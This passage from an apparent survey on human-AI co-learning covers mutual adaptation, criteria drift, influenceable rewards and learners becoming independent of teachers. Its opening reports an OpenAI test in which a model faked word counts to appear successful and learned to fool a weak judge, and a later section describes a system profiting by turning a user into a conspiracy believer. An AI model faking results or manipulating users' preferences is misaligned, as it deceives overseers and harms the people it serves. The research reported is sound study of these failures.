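In one test, a model had to write sentences of certain lengths and added false word counts to appear successful. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that the model admitted this in its confession. During training, its confessions became more accurate even as its answers became better at fooling a weak judge.

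Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, OpenAI reports a 4.4% probability that the model misbehaved and didn't confess. If this is a share of all test cases, it also depends on how often the model misbehaved. For example, if the model misbehaved in a fifth of the cases, it failed to confess in 22% of those. OpenAI adds that most errors in the confessions came from confusion rather than an attempt to hide something. A model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed, and its trainers still need a way to check whether its confessions are true.

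## Co-learning: teachers who change and learners who become independent

In co-learning, teacher and learner both change in response to each other. Suppose $\theta_t$ is the teacher's rule for choosing signals at time $t$, and $\phi_t$ is the learner's rule for interpreting them and acting. Each party revises its own rule using $D_t$, the record of what has passed between them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = g(\theta_t, D_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = f(\phi_t, D_t)$$

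The record depends on both rules, so a change in either party affects what the other learns next. Most of the methods described so far assume that $\theta$ never changes, which means the learner is adapting to a fixed teacher. When $\phi$ is fixed instead, the person is only getting used to a tool, as she would to a stiff joystick.

Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, found that some studies use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. They cite van Zoelen's narrower definition of co-learning, in which two stages alternate. The partners first adapt their behaviour to the task and to each other, which is co-adaptation, and then communicate to keep up the behaviour that works. Kumar and colleagues classify 84% of the papers they reviewed as describing two-way adaptation, but two parties can both improve without either one's progress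 depending on the other's.

### Freezing one party

To test for this dependence, an experimenter can freeze one party and see whether the other's gain disappears. With four groups of pairs, the success rates might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Teacher keeps her original signals | Teacher may change her signals |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's updates switched off | 40% | 55% |
| Robot may learn | 60% | 90% |

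The teacher's adaptation alone adds 15 points, and the robot's learning alone adds 20. If these gains were independent, pairs in which both changed would reach 75%, but they reach 90%. The teacher's adaptation therefore adds 30 points when the robot is learning, compared with 15 when the robot is frozen.

Experimenters can't stop a person from learning the way they can freeze a program. They can instead bring in a new teacher for each session, or use the same machine before and after an adaptive phase. Reddy and colleagues reuse data from a study in which 12 people typed by eye gaze with a fixed interface, then with one that adapted to them, then with the fixed one again. Because the interface is the same in the first and last phases, any difference between them must come from the person.

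Mirsky and colleagues argue that studies of co-learning should measure changes in both the person and the machine, including whether the person's knowledge and skills last after the assistance ends. Measuring only success at the task isn't enough, because success can rise while the person becomes more dependent on the machine or keeps a misconception.

### Why both can learn and still fail

When both parties learn at once, each learns from the past behavior of a partner who has since changed. Suppose the teacher in the corridor has pressed button A 20 times, and changed its meaning from "correct" to "wrong" after the first ten. A robot that gives every press equal weight concludes that A means nothing. If the robot discards the first ten presses, it gets the current meaning right but has half as much evidence. The teacher may also soon change the code again because the robot seems to be ignoring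 her.

Two sensible changes can also cancel out. Suppose the teacher presses A for "correct", but the robot thinks B means "correct". After a failed round, she presses both buttons together, which both know means "we misunderstood each other". Each then swaps the meanings of the two buttons, so they still disagree.

| Round | Teacher's button for "correct" | Button the robot reads as "correct" |
|---|---|---|
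| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | A | B |

Each party makes the right correction for how its partner behaved in the previous round, so they never match. If just one of them had swapped, they would have agreed in round 2.

The Architect-Builder algorithm solves this problem by making its two programs take turns, freezing one while the other learns. A robot's designer can copy half of this arrangement, for example by updating the robot only overnight, but the human teacher will keep learning during the day.

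Another option is for the two parties to change at different speeds. If the teacher swaps with probability $p$ after a failure and the robot with probability $q$, they match in the next round with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

The chance that exactly one party swaps is 0 if both always swap, 0.5 if each swaps half the time, and 0.82 if one swaps 90% of the time and the other 10%. In the last case, the faster party has a partner who hardly changes. The interface built by Reddy and colleagues similarly keeps each setting for ten episodes, which gives the person time to adjust. The drawback is that the faster party may adapt to a poor code, such as the reversed mouse that some of their participants learned to use.

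The robot could also model how the teacher learns. If it expects her to swap, it can keep its own reading. But if she also expects the robot to swap, she will keep hers, and they stay mismatched. Thinking one step further doesn't help if both do it, because each then expects the other to keep its reading, so both swap and are still mismatched. Modelling the partner works here only if the two reason differently.

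*NestRL* (2026) proposes a training method for mutual adaptation between people and AI agents, and reports a similar division of roles. Its L2 agents took the initiative or probed their partner, while its L1 agents waited and followed. According to the paper, nested training raised success rates by producing this co-adaptation. In the study, 25 people also played Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, for ten episodes with each agent and rated their workload after each round. Ten episodes may be enough to get used to a partner, but they leave little time to observe the two repeatedly adapting to each other.

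### How learners change the way people teach

In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) asked 59 adults with little or no experience of robots to teach a humanoid robot eight everyday actions. The movement itself mattered for some actions, such as cleaning a window with a sponge, while only the final position mattered for others, such as hanging up a phone. After each demonstration, the robot either copied the whole movement or moved the object straight to its final position. Participants could then repeat the demonstration as often as they liked.

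People gave 2.64 demonstrations on average when the robot reproduced only the final position, compared with 1.56 when it copied the whole movement. They gave the most, 2.99, when the robot left out a movement that mattered. People also took longer over the first demonstration of each action when the robot's eyes followed the object (9.0 seconds on average) than when it stared straight ahead (6.7 seconds).

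A robot that looked around at random had almost the same effect, at 8.9 seconds. People may therefore slow down for any learner that seems to be looking, even if it isn't following what they do.

The robot in this study didn't learn. It responded to a given action the same way however often the person demonstrated it, so only the people adapted, which is half of co-learning. The people could also act, whereas a teacher who can only send signals has to respond to misunderstanding in other ways. Vollmer, Leidner and colleagues (2023), in *From Interactive to Co-Constructive Task Learning*, cite studies in which people tried to regain an inattentive robot's attention and matched their words and actions to the robot's. They propose that a teacher should use a robot's behaviour to work out how it understands the task, and choose her next cue accordingly.

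A learner can also use its influence to ask a question without words. The 2014 study suggests that a robot could deliberately reproduce only the final position of a demonstrated movement. If the teacher repeats the demonstration and emphasises the movement, the robot learns that the movement matters, though this takes the teacher some time.

In the cursor experiment by Reddy and colleagues, both the participants and the interface could change. Participants at first wandered away from the target and later moved towards it in straight lines. Across users and interfaces, rankings by mutual-information score and by performance were similar, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, participants used each random setting for only ten episodes and the adaptive interface for up to 300. The adaptive interface's settings also converged, so participants got more practice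 with similar settings. A group that practised with one random setting for 300 episodes would show how much people could learn without the interface adapting to them.

In the first author's Lunar Lander game, no gesture in the final interface fired the left thruster without also firing the main engine. He adapted by alternating between that combination and the right thruster, which still let him descend.

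The team studies that Kumar and colleagues reviewed range in size from two people, in a marble-maze game, to 170, in a study of mutual adaptation by Nikolaidis and others. In 2021, van Zoelen and others looked for patterns of co-adaptation between 18 people and a robot. Such patterns show how partners change together, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from mutual change without comparing against a partner that doesn't adapt.

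### Teachers who discover what they want

A teacher may change her signals because she has changed her mind about the goal, or because she didn't fully know it at first. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine industry practitioners who used a tool to check how well a language model picked out the names of things mentioned in 100 tweets. Participants gave some of the model's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool used these grades to choose automatic checks for the rest.

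Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading also changed their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answers, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

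One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't consider bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. A learner would think this teacher was reliable, even though the grades no longer reflected the teacher's opinion. A study with nine people and one main task is too small to show how common criteria drift is, but it does show that a teacher's goal can depend on what the learner has produced.

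Suppose a teacher grades 20 answers that each contain one wrong item, rejecting the first ten and accepting the next ten after relaxing her standard. A learner that assumes her standard is fixed but her grading is noisy concludes that such answers have a 50% chance of being acceptable, while one that takes the order into account learns that she now accepts them. Asking her to compare two answers at the same time would avoid some of this confusion, because she would judge both by the same standard. Vollmer and colleagues cite a study in which a robot learned movements better when people compared its attempts than when they gave each an absolute score, but that study doesn't show that changing standards were the reason.

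A changed signal can have at least three explanations, and the learner should respond to each differently.

| Why the signal changed | What the teacher might say about her old verdict | What the learner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "I was wrong about that." | Replace the old verdict |
| New preference | "That was right then, but I want something else now." | Keep the old verdict as a record, but stop following it |
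| Learner's influence | Either of these | Find out what she would have wanted with a different learner |

Asking the teacher may separate a correction from a new preference, but it can't rule out that the model influenced the teacher. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule might have realised that it was too strict. They might also have lowered their standards because the model kept breaking it. To tell these apart, an experimenter could randomly assign people to a better or a worse model and see whether they end up with different standards.

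Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formalise this problem. They let the reward function $R_\theta$ depend on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The learner's action can change this state as well as the world:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

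In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it gains by changing him. Unlike in the earlier cases of misled judges, this can happen even if Bob understands what happened.

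Optimising for Bob's original preferences prevents this if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them, the system keeps showing them to him and may stop him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and find flaws in all of them. Some encourage undesirable influence, while others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action.

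We can't tell from the mathematics which influence is acceptable, because the same numbers could describe a piano teacher who persuades a reluctant pupil to practise until he enjoys it. Carroll and colleagues point out that people often help each other acceptably without a general theory of changing preferences, and hope AI assistants can too.

In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025), a person and a program develop a system of symbols together, without assuming that one of them knows the answer or giving either one's proposals special authority. This suits naming, where many systems could work equally well, but it suits a wheelchair less well, because the user's destination should count for more than the wheelchair's suggestion.

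### When the teacher falls silent

A learner can follow signals perfectly without learning the task. Suppose one robot in the corridor has learned that A means "step right" and B means "step left", while another has learned that the target is cell 4. Both walk straight to the target while the teacher signals before every step. If she stops signalling, the second robot still walks straight there, but the first has no instructions. If it chooses steps at random, it takes the direct route from cell 1 only one time in eight.

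In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) look to child development for a way to end this dependence. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children turn other people's guidance into speech addressed to themselves and eventually into inner speech. A parent who first talks a child through a puzzle can later leave the child to do it alone. This temporary help is called scaffolding. Only one of the six kinds of artificial agent they compared internalised its tutor's guidance.

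In the simplest version, the learner predicts the message the teacher would have sent and then responds to its own prediction. If $\hat\pi_A(m \mid s)$ is its model of her messages and $\pi_B(a \mid s,m)$ is its usual response to them, then its policy without her is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_m \hat\pi_A(m \mid s)\,\pi_B(a \mid s,m)$$

Suppose the robot predicts "right" with probability 0.95 in each of the first three cells and obeys its predicted message 98% of the time. It then steps right in each cell with probability $0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.02 \approx 0.93$, so it takes the direct route from cell 1 about 81% of the time.

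This works only if the robot knows which goal each message was for. If the teacher sent the robot to cell 2 half of the time and to cell 4 the other half, the robot would have heard "left" and "right" equally often in cell 3. A model that ignores the goal would then make it choose between them at random.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* tests two ways of internalising written comments. In self-distillation, described earlier, the model learns to give its corrected answer the first time. In feedback modelling, it also learns to predict the teacher's comment $c$ on its answer $y$ to a question $x$, by reducing the average of

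$$-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$$

The paper then measures how often the model is right on its first attempt, without any comments. The table shows the results for three kinds of reasoning puzzle and a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Correct first attempts | Before training | Trained on one attempt | Trained on two attempts, with comments | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
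| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Ordinary training with comments improved first attempts no more than training without them, except on Binary Matrix. The model could learn to correct itself after a comment without learning to answer correctly on its first attempt. Both methods of internalising comments did better, though the gain was much smaller in mathematics.

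A very helpful teacher can make independence harder to learn. In a common training method, the model learns from differences between its second attempts. If 95% of these are right after the teacher's comment, all eight attempts in a group will be right about two-thirds of the time, leaving no difference in correctness to learn from. The paper's self-distillation method instead compares second attempts with first ones, so the model keeps learning until it can succeed without help.

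The model trained to predict comments could also criticise and revise its own answers, which improved its results, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds. The teacher in these experiments was a much larger language model that commented throughout training. The results therefore show that a learner can internalise detailed comments, but not that a person could supply enough of them.

Comparing performance with and without the teacher shows how dependent a learner is, but one test without the teacher isn't enough. A robot that has memorised three steps to the right will pass the corridor test if it always starts in cell 1. Starting it in cell 5 would reveal the problem. Changing the target and letting the teacher signal again would show whether the robot can still be taught. A test after a long break would show whether its learning lasts.

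Independence is also a drawback if the teacher's goal changes. A learner that has internalised her comments will keep applying her old criteria, including any mistakes in them, even if her preferences have changed. A possible compromise, based on scaffolding, is for the teacher to stop guiding individual steps but still set the goal and check the results.

A learner that asks for help only when it is unsure what the teacher would say can miss a change in her goal. If the target moves to cell 2 while she is silent, a robot that is 95% sure she would say "right" has little reason to ask. If it also checks the target with her before every tenth episode, it can go to the wrong cell at most nine times before it finds out.
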